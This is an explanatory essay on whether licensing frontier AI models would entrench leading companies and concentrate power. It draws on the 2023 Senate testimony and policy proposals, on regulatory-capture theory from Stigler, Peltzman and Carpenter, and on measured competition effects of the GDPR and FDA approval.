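# Does Licensing Frontier AI Entrench Leading Companies and Concentrate Power?

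## The argument and the terms it uses

Proposals to license frontier AI would require developers to get a government body's approval before training or releasing a frontier model, which is a general-purpose model at least as capable as the best models then in existence. Supporters argue that such a model could do harm that no fine or lawsuit could repair, for example by helping an amateur make a biological weapon, so someone should check it beforehand. Critics reply that licensing protects the leading companies, lets them shape the rules, and leaves a few firms or the state in control of powerful AI.

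### The proposals of 2023

The idea reached a wide audience on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. In Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing, Altman asks for a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He wanted to exempt start-ups, independent researchers and open-source projects. When Senator Cory Booker asked whether it was dangerous for so few companies to lead the field, Altman said it was, but saw an advantage in the authorities having fewer developers to watch. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who testified beside him, wanted developers to make a safety case before they got a licence, but he also warned of rules so heavy "that only the big players can do it". Altman's position has since shifted. Fortune (2025) contrasted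 his 2023 testimony with his return to the Senate two years later, when he asked for regulation that "does not slow us down".

In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) turned the proposal into a design. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, as well as academics and think-tank researchers. They started from three difficulties: dangerous abilities can appear in a model without warning, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model after release, and models spread quickly. They proposed safety standards, reporting to the government, and enforcement, which could extend to requiring a licence to release a frontier model and perhaps to develop one. They would reserve licences for the riskiest activities and thought the models of 2023 might not justify them.

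Anderljung and colleagues' list of limitations already contains much of the critics' case. Licensing could concentrate power in the licensed companies, governments could abuse their new authority, and an agency that relies on industry expertise could come to share industry's view. They suggested subsidies for smaller developers, powers to stop abuses of market dominance, and a waiting period before former regulators may work for the companies they regulated.

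Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, rejected licensing in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published on the site AI as Normal Technology. They argued that malicious developers would ignore the licence, so governments would have to monitor data centres, and more of them as training became cheaper. The cost of training an image classifier to a fixed level of performance fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. They estimated that Falcon, then one of the most capable open-source language models, had cost less than $1 million to train, on 384 chips over 60 days. They argued that licensing would gain a few years at most, while concentrating the industry and worsening five risks, including security flaws that thousands of applications share because they run on the same model.

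The two halves of this critique conflict unless licensing binds some developers and fails to reach others, because a licence that nobody can enforce cannot protect the leading companies for long. A start-up that needs investors and customers would have to comply, for example, while a criminal group could operate without a licence. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, expected something similar in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), where he compared developers who would build on freely available models with the pirate radio stations that his agency used to hunt down.

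### A chain of four claims

The objection in full runs through four steps:

1. Licensing raises the cost of entry to the frontier.
2. Fewer firms therefore reach it.
3. Those firms, or the state, gain power that others cannot check.
4. That concentration of power raises the risk of catastrophe.

Each step can fail while the others hold, and different evidence bears on each.

The first step of the argument is that licensing creates a barrier to entry, meaning a cost or legal hurdle that falls more heavily on entrants (companies trying to join a market) than on incumbents (companies already established in it). A high licence cost alone does not meet this definition. If compliance costs $5 million a year, it takes up half a percent of a $1 billion budget but a quarter of a $20 million one. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) attributes the problem to rules that only large laboratories can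 afford, and recommends requirements in proportion to a model's capability, along with grants for academic and non-profit developers. A law that exempts small developers may therefore avoid creating the barrier that the rest of the argument depends on. Economic theory, the text of statutes and estimates of compliance costs can test whether licensing creates such a barrier.

A licensing requirement can be a real barrier to entry and still not reduce the number of frontier developers, because something else may already keep entrants out. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that just five companies control the leading models and attributes this to the cost of data and computing hardware. A start-up that cannot afford the chips would be kept out with or without licensing. Measuring the effect therefore means comparing the number of frontier developers under licensing with the number there would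 be without it, which requires market data and evidence from industries where economists could observe firms before and after a rule took effect. Some proposals, however, aim to reduce the number of developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how private companies could join a single US-led public-private project, and acknowledges that this would concentrate power further, "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one".

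The argument most often goes wrong in moving from few firms to unchecked power. Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market's sales or capacity. Power concentration means that so few people or organizations hold political, military or economic control that others can no longer check them. A company with 80 percent of sales may still lose in court and pay its taxes, while a much smaller one may influence a ministry. Lobbying records and the history of other regulated industries are better evidence of concentrated power than market shares, though the AI researcher Jeremy Howard has argued that unequal access to the strongest models would itself produce such power.

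One way licensing could concentrate power is through regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry's interests over the public's. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives reasons to expect this in AI, where the technology changes fast, companies know far more than their regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* adds the opposite danger, "the regulator itself as the threat". An agency with enough authority over AI companies could demand hidden access to their systems, press them into working with intelligence services, or punish those that fall out of political favour. This danger does not depend on licensing reducing the number of firms. The remedies for the two dangers also conflict, since giving an agency enough power to resist the companies gives it enough to misuse them.

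There is no track record for the last step, from concentrated power to catastrophe, so writers rely on scenarios, formal models and historical analogy. These can show that a path is possible but give little idea how likely it is. One reply is that a government can watch and restrain a few developers more easily than many. Another is that diffusion, the spread of powerful AI to many developers and users, is also dangerous because it gives the same abilities to people who would misuse them. Fewer developers might also mean less of a race, in which the rewards for arriving first tempt each developer to trade safety for speed. A person can accept that licensing entrenches the leading companies and still favour it for any of these reasons.

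### The burden of proof

Most regulation penalizes a violation after it happens. Licensing instead requires the developer to show that a model is safe enough before acting, which is why Anderljung and colleagues call it "anticipatory." If the evidence is unclear, the regulator refuses the license. Marcus based his proposal on the US Food and Drug Administration, which requires a drug company to show that a medicine's benefits outweigh its harms before selling it.

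The weight of this burden depends on whether anyone can measure safety. Gregory Smith, a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation who views licensing favourably, conceded in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024) that the science of AI evaluation was "very much in its infancy". Where no accepted test exists, officials have to use their judgement, which leaves more room for capture and political favouritism. The size of the danger can be as uncertain as the safety of the model. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Guha, Lawrence and colleagues found that browsing Wikipedia gave much the same pointers toward causing a pandemic as chatbots had given in an MIT exercise. They doubted that controls on language models were the right tool against biological weapons. Their comparison concerns the chatbots of 2023 and is little evidence about later ones.

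Precaution can also count against licensing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* treats the concentration of power in companies or states as a risk of AI in itself, and describes concentration through AI infrastructure as "nearly impossible to reverse once established". Anyone who takes that risk seriously and wants proof of safety before a dangerous step should also want the government to prove that a licensing regime is safe before creating it. A strict rule of precaution then forbids both unlicensed models and licensing, so it can't be used to choose between them.

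What remains is a comparison. Let *a* be the amount by which licensing lowers the probability of a catastrophe from misuse or accident, and *b* the amount by which it raises the probability of one from concentrated power. If the losses in the two cases are *A* and *B*, licensing lowers the expected loss only when

*a* × *A* > *b* × *B*.

Both *a* and *b* measure a change from a world without licensing, and that world may already be concentrated. Nobody has reliable figures for *a* or *b*. Licensing has some advantage because a legislature can repeal it, whereas nobody can recall an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the trained parameters, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it). But that advantage may shrink over time. Wheeler saw radio licences give their holders economic and then political power, which they used for their own benefit. Companies in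 that position would fight a repeal.

### From disclosure to prior approval

Licensing is the strictest of several kinds of AI regulation, and an argument against it may not apply to the milder ones. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a 2023 policy brief by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, distinguishes four kinds.

| Rule | What the developer must do | Can the government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
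| Disclosure | Give the public information about a model's data, design or performance | No |
| Registration | Notify or file with the government | Only if it can refuse the filing |
| Audit | Let an auditor check the model against a law or standard | Only if the law attaches that consequence to failure |
| Licensing | Obtain approval before training or release | Yes |

Registration is a form of licensing if the government can refuse it. Other designs fall just short of licensing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a framework that requires a government evaluation before release, but the evaluator cannot block the model, and the developer may go ahead if the evaluation misses its deadline. A federal bill of June 2026 relies on private audits after training, and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, stressed that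 it gives no agency a veto over releases. *Certified Safe* (2024), by contrast, urged governments to consider full "approval regulation", which is licensing as defined here. De facto licensing is government control over releases that works like a licence though no law requires one. The Center for American Progress saw such a practice in the US government's handling of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in 2026.

Guha and colleagues warned that licensing could burden developers with fewer resources and consolidate the market, but added that many of their concerns also apply to disclosure, registration and audits. Any rule with a fixed cost burdens a small firm more than a large one. A licence differs from these other measures in its power to exclude, which Wheeler calls its "first reality".

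A licence can apply at three stages of a model's development. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a frontier model there and another to offer the finished model to customers. Anderljung and colleagues compare a release licence to drug approval. For the training stage, they point to experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate in the United States before anyone may test them. They want some control that early because thieves can steal a model before its release and because companies use their models internally first. The stage matters for competition because a firm that fails to get a release licence has already paid for training, while a training licence can stop a firm before it has built anything to show investors.

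### Compute thresholds and market concentration

A licensing system also needs a rule for which developers must have a licence. The usual proposal is a compute threshold, which would require a licence for training that uses more than a set amount of computation. This is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Anderljung and colleagues give 10^26 FLOP as an example. A developer can work out the total before training starts, and because computation is expensive, any developer that exceeds the threshold can probably afford to comply. Altman told the senators that a compute threshold was the easiest test, but that he would prefer one based on what a model can do, such as helping to create new biological agents. Microsoft similarly proposed a compute threshold as a stopgap while work on capability tests continued, according to Axios.

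Better algorithms get more ability from the same computation, so models below a fixed threshold can become more capable over time. If the computation needed for a given ability fell 44-fold in seven years, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP at the start would take about 2.3 × 10^24 at the end, far below a threshold of 10^26. The regulator could keep the threshold and let dangerous models go unlicensed, or lower it and require smaller companies to get licences. Anderljung and colleagues suggest lowering it by formula. Guha and colleagues point out that a developer could also avoid the threshold by training several models below it and combining their outputs.

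The standard measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares. With shares in percent, it ranges from near zero for a market of many tiny firms to 10,000 for a monopoly. Four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent give an index of 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the smallest firm leaves and the others divide its customers in proportion to their size, the index rises to about 3,580. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index, which falls from 3.3 to 2.8 in this example.

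The index depends on which market one measures, because a company's share can differ widely between chatbot subscriptions, sales to software developers and computing capacity. It also counts only companies already in the market, so it can stay the same even when licensing rules deter start-ups from entering.

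## What economic theory predicts when a licence is required

A licence requirement can keep firms out of a market even if nobody intends it to. The simplest reason is that much of the cost of complying is fixed, so a small firm pays about as much as a large one.

### Fixed costs and delay

Suppose a licence costs every developer $30 million a year for evaluations, security and lawyers. That is 0.3 percent of revenue for a firm earning $10 billion and 30 percent for one earning $100 million. If both firms make a 20 percent profit before paying for the licence, the large firm's profit falls from $2 billion to $1.97 billion, while the small firm's $20 million profit becomes a $10 million loss. A firm with a profit margin *m* before the licence needs revenue of *F*/*m* to cover a fixed cost *F*, which is $150 million in this example. Investors may fund a start-up with less revenue than that if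 they expect it to grow, so the licence stops only those whose prospects don't justify the extra losses.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index can miss this effect almost entirely. Suppose the $10 billion firm is the leader in the earlier four-firm example, with 40 percent of the market. The smallest firm, whose exit raised the index from 3,000 to about 3,580, then earns $2.5 billion, so the licence costs it only 1.2 percent of revenue. The licence is a real danger to the firm earning $100 million. If that firm had also been in this market, its exit would have raised the index by only about 24 points, even if it would otherwise have become the next leader.

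*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that provides a language model and the firms that build products on it. In this setting, a safety requirement can make the provider invest more in safety, but one that is too strict may drive it out of the market. The paper assumes that audits work and fines are large enough to make firms comply. It also includes subsidies for safety investment, which lower a developer's costs instead of raising them.

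Delay also hurts a small firm more. In another hypothetical case, a start-up with $60 million in the bank spends $5 million a month and can't earn anything until the regulator approves its model. A nine-month review uses up three quarters of its money. An established company can keep selling its older models while it waits.

Delay can favour established firms even when the regulator treats everyone alike. Daniel Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, modelled a regulator deciding when to approve a new product, with drugs as the main application. The regulator watches test results come in over time. The harm it has observed by time *t* is

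*X*(*t*) = *μt* + *σz*(*t*),

where *μ* is the product's true danger and *σz*(*t*) is random noise. More testing helps the regulator tell the two apart, but patients and manufacturers want a decision. Because an approval is costly to reverse, the regulator waits until the benefit of approving outweighs both the likely damage to its reputation and the value of learning more.

In Carpenter's model, firms have no political influence over the regulator, but larger, older firms still have an advantage. Because the regulator knows them better, firms that submit more applications can expect faster and more likely approval, even if their safety record is below average. The regulator also approves the first products for a disease faster than later ones, even when the later ones are better. The same reasoning suggests that an AI regulator would take longer to approve an open-weight model, which nobody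 can recall, than one that the developer runs on its own servers and can withdraw.

### Standards, expertise and thresholds

A regulator needs a standard for judging applicants, and the leading developers' own practices are an obvious source. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists safeguards that a governance system might encourage, such as monitoring how customers use a model. Ball notes that developers of open-weight models often can't do this, because other people run the model on their own machines. If a licence required such monitoring, those developers would fail however safe their models were. Ball also sees an advantage in following the leaders, because good practice at the largest firms gives the rest of the industry a benchmark.

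Standards can also narrow the range of technology that firms try. Steven Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, argues that the first firms into a market are the first to gain political influence, which they can use to lobby for standards that suit their own technical approach. Later entrants foresee this and copy the incumbents' approach to avoid being disadvantaged by the rules. The industry may then settle on whatever approach its first firms happened to try. The number of competitors could stay the same, so counting firms would not detect the loss of variety.

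Regulators also depend on incumbents for knowledge. Ball points out that officials find it hard not to defer to companies that understand the technology better than they do, and that this deference can arise from ordinary working contact, without corruption. More competition may not solve this problem. Callander cites earlier work with H. Li which found that when a market is more competitive, policymakers have more difficulty learning what firms know about possible harms. This gives some theoretical support to the claim that a few developers are easier to oversee than many.

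Exempting small firms spares them the fixed cost but gives them a reason to stay small. Suppose the $30 million licence applies only to firms with revenue above $500 million, and the profit margin is again 20 percent. A firm at the threshold makes $100 million in profit. Once it crosses, it needs revenue of $650 million to make the same profit, because the profit on the extra $150 million in sales only pays for the licence. In general, if the licence costs *F* and the profit margin is *m*, a firm gains from crossing a threshold *T* only when its revenue exceeds *T* + *F*/*m*. A developer that doubles its sales every year will reach that level within months, so the incentive matters mainly to specialist firms that grow slowly.

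A compute threshold similarly encourages developers to train models just below it. Ball adds that many thresholds did not cover the first reasoning models, which were plainly at the frontier but gained much of their ability from further training after the main run. He would rather regulate whole companies than single models. That would make it harder for a company to escape regulation by adjusting a training run, but it would also tie the regulator more closely to a few named firms.

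### Why an industry might want to be regulated

The effects described so far could occur under an impartial regulator. George Stigler went further in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), where he treated regulation as a good that industries demand and politicians supply. He argued that, as a rule, it is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit."

Stigler named four things an industry may want from the state: subsidies, control over entry by rivals, measures that affect substitutes and complements, and help in fixing prices. He argued that a powerful industry may choose something other than cash because a subsidy attracts newcomers, who then take a share of it. US quotas on imported oil, for example, cost consumers about $5 billion a year, twice the cash payment that would have pleased the industry equally well. But existing refiners would have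 had to share that cash with every new refiner. He therefore predicted that any industry with enough political power would try to control entry. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since it was created in 1938.

He tested the theory on the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to the roads. States set higher limits where farmers owned more trucks, where railways carried freight over longer distances and so competed less with trucks, and where roads were better. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The result is consistent with farmers and railways competing to influence the limits. But better roads can bear heavier trucks, so a regulator acting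 for the public would also have set higher limits where roads were better.

Stigler identified limits to his theory that matter for AI. He wrote that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. When the government allocated the oil quotas, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8 percent. Public procedures also cause costly delays and let outsiders take part in the industry's decisions. An industry that obtains a licensing system may therefore not get the one it wanted, and its largest firm may gain less than the smaller ones.

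Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, extended the theory in 1976 to include other organized groups that the industry has to compete and bargain with. In an essay for *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, 2022), he also distinguished the creation of a regulator from its later conduct. Industries often, perhaps usually, fight new regulation because they have learned to live with the existing rules. Once the regulator exists, the industry usually has a large say in what it does, because it has more at stake than any single consumer and can organize more easily. On this account, AI companies could sincerely oppose a licensing law and still end up shaping it. Peltzman also accepted that a rule can both improve safety and burden small firms. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) gives drug approval and the 2010 US banking reforms as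 his examples.

The economist Bruce Yandle explained in 1983 how such rules find public support. In his parable of the "Bootleggers and Baptists", Baptists want a ban on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, while bootleggers want it because it closes their legal competitors for the day. The Baptists argue for the ban in public, and the bootleggers profit from it. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the parable to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and incumbent companies as the bootleggers. The parable applies whether or not the Baptists are right about the harm. It predicts that where several measures would protect the public equally well, incumbents will back the one that keeps rivals out.

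### Whether AI is unusually open to capture

Metcalf's *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) argues that safety rules for AI have enormous potential for capture, which it defines as powerful organizations using regulation to enrich themselves unjustly. It also criticizes several existing proposals for preventing capture. *Law Proofing the Future* draws on this paper in the reasons it gives, described earlier, for expecting capture in AI. The argument establishes that AI regulation is vulnerable to capture, but not how often capture would occur.

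In surveys that Metcalf cites, 62 to 79 percent of respondents support AI regulation. Stigler's theory depends on a public too uninterested to resist the industry, so it may apply less well to AI, which may attract more attention than trucking did. But people who support regulation in general may pay no attention to the testing rules that decide which start-ups qualify for a licence.

Callander and *Law Proofing the Future* draw opposite lessons about timing. Callander worries about waiting, because a government learns about the harms of AI only as people use it, and by the time it knows what to do, the industry may be strong enough to stop it from acting. *Law Proofing the Future* warns that early laws written for a specific technology lock in early designs and protect incumbents, and argues for relying on general law instead, such as the rules on negligence and fraud. A government that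 acts early faces a weaker industry but knows less about what to require, so it relies more on that industry for advice.

### The regulator's own interests and Ball's alternative

Theories of capture focus on companies, but regulators have interests too. In the collection by Lancieri and colleagues, the Harvard economist Andrei Shleifer gives the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which paused Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine after seven cases of blood clots among seven million doses. Shleifer saw this as a result of officials' incentives, not capture. Officials suffer serious consequences if a product they approved kills a few people, but almost none if thousands fall ill while they wait. An AI regulator with the same incentives would refuse or delay licences too often, which would do the most harm to the firms least able to wait.

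Ball makes a broader argument from public choice economics, which studies officials, politicians and lobbyists as people with their own incentives. In his view, technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to shut out competitors in recent decades, and other groups may be the greater danger. Teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies stand to lose income to AI. A central regulator would give them a single place to press for restrictions, such as a rule that a licensed professional must check an AI system's work. Such rules could hold back large and small developers alike, so they would not necessarily entrench any AI company.

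He proposes instead that several private regulators compete. A government commission would license these regulators, which would set safety standards and audit developers every year. Developers that chose to join would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing their models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

Competing regulators might attract customers by being lenient. Carpenter and his co-editor David Moss describe banks that chose their legal form to come under the least demanding regulator. Ball answers that the commission could revoke the licence of a negligent private body, which would remove the legal protection of every developer it had certified and so give each developer a reason to avoid a lax regulator. The threat is weaker if one body certifies all the leading companies, because revoking its licence would expose the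 whole industry to lawsuits at once. Ball also suggests making staff sell their shares in AI companies and limiting how many staff come from the industry.

Ball's plan is voluntary, so it involves no licence to develop AI in the sense used here. It could still disadvantage entrants. A start-up that can't afford certification would face lawsuits that its larger rivals were protected from, and investors would take that into account.

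### Telling capture from coincidence

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue that people diagnose capture far too easily. They define it as the repeated steering of regulation away from the public interest and toward the industry's interest, "by the intent and action of the industry itself." To establish capture, a critic has to give a falsifiable account of what the public interest requires, show that policy moved away from it toward the industry's interest, and show that the industry deliberately caused an appreciable part of that shift.

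A benefit to large firms is not enough to show regulatory capture. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to the US limits on cotton dust once they had complied, and presumed that they valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, public support or the difficulty of changing any US law would explain the rule's survival equally well. In Carpenter's model, large firms gain advantages without capture, and he reports that the model fits the behaviour of the US drug regulator far better than Stigler's theory does.

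An industry's support for a rule is weak evidence that the rule would protect leading companies from competition. A developer may ask for licensing because it wants to exclude rivals, because it fears that a careless competitor's accident would discredit the whole industry, or because it expects harsher regulation otherwise. Altman's 2023 request for a licensing agency is consistent with all of these motives. Opposition is also weak evidence that a rule would not benefit those companies. In the collection by Lancieri and colleagues, Carpenter recalls that the drug companies that stood to gain most from the US laws of 1938 and 1962 fought them hard.

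Capture can also weaken regulation, which Carpenter and Moss call "corrosive capture". The 17 policy experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* worried mainly about weak, missing or lopsided AI rules. The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* found 249 cases that fitted patterns of corporate capture in 100 articles published around four policy events between 2023 and 2025. This is evidence of widespread industry influence, but the count cannot establish how much any rule changed or who changed it. Some critics of licensing use "capture" to mean a barrier to entry and others use it to mean a weak regulator, so evidence for one concern doesn't support the other.

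Even proven capture does not necessarily justify abolishing a licence. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if the public would be better off with no regulation or a complete replacement. They suspect that weak capture is common and think governments can reduce it. Contributors to their book discuss consumer advocates, the courts and the White House office that reviews regulations as possible checks. Callander proposes either a new agency dedicated to AI or an industry structure that keeps money, jobs and public goodwill from concentrating in the same firms.

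These safeguards would do little about the advantages that established companies have even without capture. An official who has never met a lobbyist still knows more about a company that has filed twenty applications than about one filing its first. Deadlines for decisions and help with application costs would do more for new applicants, though a strict deadline also gives officials less time to find dangers.

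### The size of the effect

Theory gives good reasons to expect licensing to burden entrants more than incumbents, but there are exceptions. Customers who can't judge a model's safety may trust an unknown start-up more once the government has approved its product. Politics can also favour small firms, as it did with the oil quotas.

The size of the burden depends on the models' inputs. If the licence in the invented example cost $3 million instead of $30 million, the revenue needed to cover it would fall from $150 million to $15 million. If a developer must spend $1 billion on training before it can compete at the frontier, a $30 million licence adds 3 percent to that cost, which would seldom decide whether it enters. A year's delay could cost it far more, because its model might be out of date by the time it went on sale.

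## Measured effects of regulation on competition in other industries

Economists have measured competition before and after rules changed in several other industries. Much of the recent research concerns the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018 and limits how organizations collect, use and share personal data. The GDPR does not require a regulator's approval to launch a website or an app, so this research is evidence about compliance costs and legal risk, not about a regulator's power to refuse approval. Drug and medical device rules give regulators that power, so they resemble licensing more closely.

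### Websites and their suppliers after the GDPR

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the vendors that supply websites with services such as advertising and audience measurement. They repeatedly scanned more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, appearing as a visitor from France, and recorded which vendors each site used. One week after the GDPR took effect, the average site used 12.4 vendors, down 15 percent from 14.5. Sites tended to keep the largest vendors, so market concentration, as measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, rose.

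| Market | Index before the GDPR | Change after one week | Change after 27 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vendors | 146 | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | 348 | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Hosting | 1,892 | +2.3% | −1.5% |
| Audience measurement | 4,116 | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Social media | 4,251 | +3.8% | −3.6% |

Google and Facebook account for all of the early rise. Without their services, the index for all vendors would have fallen by 6.2 percent. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival, and then dropped one of them, kept Google 98.9 percent of the time. Google gained a larger share of a smaller market but still lost customers, as the proportion of sites using Google Analytics fell from 78 to 72 percent.

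The index for all vendors looks very low because it counts each of Google's services separately. Together, those services made up 28.8 percent of all links between sites and vendors before the GDPR and 31.9 percent a week later. Counted as one firm, Google would have contributed about 829 points to the index before the law and 1,018 after it.

Customers' choices also mattered here, whereas the theory of fixed costs concerns what a supplier spends on compliance. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites preferred large vendors because they offered a better product or a lower legal risk. Visitors' choices about consent probably had little effect, since concentration rose by similar amounts at sites with and without consent tools. A bank choosing an AI supplier might likewise favour a well-known company if it feared being blamed for the supplier's mistakes.

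### Whether the effects lasted

By the end of 2018, concentration among all vendors had returned almost to its old level. Among the four largest categories, only advertising remained more concentrated than before the GDPR, though several much smaller ones, such as security and privacy compliance, also did. Websites may have adjusted to the law, or they may have stopped worrying about it because EU regulators fined nobody in this industry until December 2020. The study can't separate these explanations. It has no clean comparison group, since the GDPR also changed the behaviour of sites outside Europe. Vendor use had also been growing by about 6 percent a year beforehand, so a return to its old level could hide a lasting reduction. The study has no data on prices, so it can't show whether the remaining vendors charged more.

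Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, in *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration rose and Google gained share. Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2026), who did have a control group, estimated in *The impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on online tracking* that the GDPR removed about four trackers per publisher, or 15 percent. HEC Paris' *Did EU Data Laws Really Rein in Online Tracking?* describes the long-run result as slower growth in tracking, not a decline. The law may thus have had a lasting effect on how much tracking websites do, but not on overall concentration. Miller and colleagues found only a limited effect on advertising trackers, but Johnson and colleagues found that advertising was the large category with the most persistent change.

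### Apps that left and apps that never appeared

Entry by new firms took longer to recover. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps had been disappearing each quarter, but 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when the GDPR took effect. About a third of all apps left in the quarters around that date. Those apps had accounted for only 3.3 percent of usage, so their exit would barely have changed a measure based on market shares.

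The fall in entry did more damage. The number of new apps fell by 47 percent, and the apps launched after the GDPR together drew a 45 percent smaller share of usage than earlier ones had at the same age. Because the two declines were nearly equal, they suggest that developers couldn't predict which apps would succeed and that the law prevented hits and failures in about the same proportion. If developers had been able to predict success, they would have abandoned only the weak apps, and usage would have fallen much less than entry. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by somewhat less, 40 percent, which suggests that developers had some foresight. Janßen and colleagues used a model of demand to estimate that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps. That estimate leaves out any value of better privacy that consumers don't notice.

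The GDPR's effect on app entry lasted longer than its effect on web vendors. About 200,000 apps entered the Play Store each quarter before the GDPR, compared with about 60,000 by 2020.

It is hard to prove that the GDPR was responsible. In the following year, 42 percent of apps by EU developers disappeared, but so did between 38 and 50 percent of apps by developers in six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan. Janßen and colleagues think the law had effects worldwide, because exits jumped suddenly and apps requesting sensitive data were almost twice as likely to leave within a quarter. In their survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements. Entry fell by about half in Apple's store too, so a change in Google's policies is an unlikely cause. But a general slowdown in the app business would have affected both stores, and the fall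 in entry is harder to tie to the law than the spike in exits.

A survey by Johnson, quoted in *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe's Privacy Regulation (GDPR)*, found that economists had "largely—though not universally" documented harms to firms from the GDPR.

### Compliance costs and entry rules across the economy

Regulation can burden mid-sized firms more heavily than the smallest ones. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (2023), by Francesco Trebbi, Miao Ben Zhang and Michael Simkovic, uses data on occupations to estimate how much US employers spend on staff who handle compliance. Between 2002 and 2014, employers spent an average of 1.34 percent of their wage bill on this work. The percentage rose with employer size up to about 500 employees and then fell. If compliance were a purely fixed cost, the percentage would have fallen steadily as size increased, so exemptions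 or weak enforcement may be sparing the smallest employers. The study measures spending on labour and doesn't establish how many firms closed or never opened because of that spending.

*The Regulation of Entry* (Djankov et al., 2002) compared the procedures, time and fees required to start a business in 85 countries. Countries with heavier requirements had more corruption and larger unofficial economies, but their public and private goods were no better. This is weak evidence about licensing AI, because corrupt governments may create more entry rules, rather than the rules causing corruption, and most of these procedures did not test whether a product was dangerous.

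### Drug and device approval

The evidence closest to the critics' prediction comes from the drug industry. *Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas, 1990) estimated how US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules affected drug companies with large and small research budgets. Smaller companies suffered "devastating reductions in research productivity". The largest companies' productivity fell only moderately, and they apparently gained overall because weaker competition increased their sales.

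Thomas used productivity trends in the United Kingdom to estimate what would have happened without the FDA's rules, so the result is only as reliable as that comparison. Drug research was changing for several reasons at once. An earlier international study, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas' *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, set out five competing explanations for the troubles of drug research in the United States. Some of the lost output may also have been drugs that did not work, since a 1962 law required companies to prove that their products were effective.

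*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025), a newer study with a stronger design, examines types of medical device that the FDA moved to a lower regulatory class. Class III devices generally need full approval based on clinical evidence, Class II devices usually go through a lighter review, and Class I devices generally need only a registered facility. In a survey of 204 mostly young firms, the average cost was $75 million for Class III, and $24 million plus a ten-month delay for Class II. Rogers compared the reclassified types with similar types that the FDA left alone. The two groups had followed similar trends before the change, which makes it more likely that the change caused the later difference.

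When the FDA moved devices from Class III, which requires full approval, to Class II, which requires a lighter review, entry by firms that had never submitted a device rose by 600 percent. Entry by established device makers into those product types rose fivefold. Moving devices from Class II to Class I increased entry by new firms by 72 percent and had no effect on entry by established ones. Full approval had thus deterred both new and established firms, while the lighter review had deterred mainly new ones. Smaller and less experienced firms produced the largest increases in innovation after both changes.

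Rogers found no significant increase in serious injuries and malfunctions after the first kind of change, and a decrease after the second. One explanation is that firms whose devices no longer needed FDA review also lost the legal defence of having complied with it, so they had more to fear from lawsuits. Safety improved mostly at larger firms, which can't escape damages through bankruptcy as easily as small ones can. But all these devices were established types whose risks regulators had studied for years, so the result is a good reason to relax approval as a technology matures, but much weaker evidence about dropping approval for a new technology whose failures nobody has yet seen.

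### Who waits longest

Approval can also burden the leader more than its followers. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Stern (2017) found that the first medical device in a new category spent 34 percent longer in review than the next one. The difference was 7.2 months, which implies average waits of about 28 months for the first device and 21 for the next. Carpenter's model of drug approval has the opposite pattern, with the regulator approving the first products for a disease faster than later ones.

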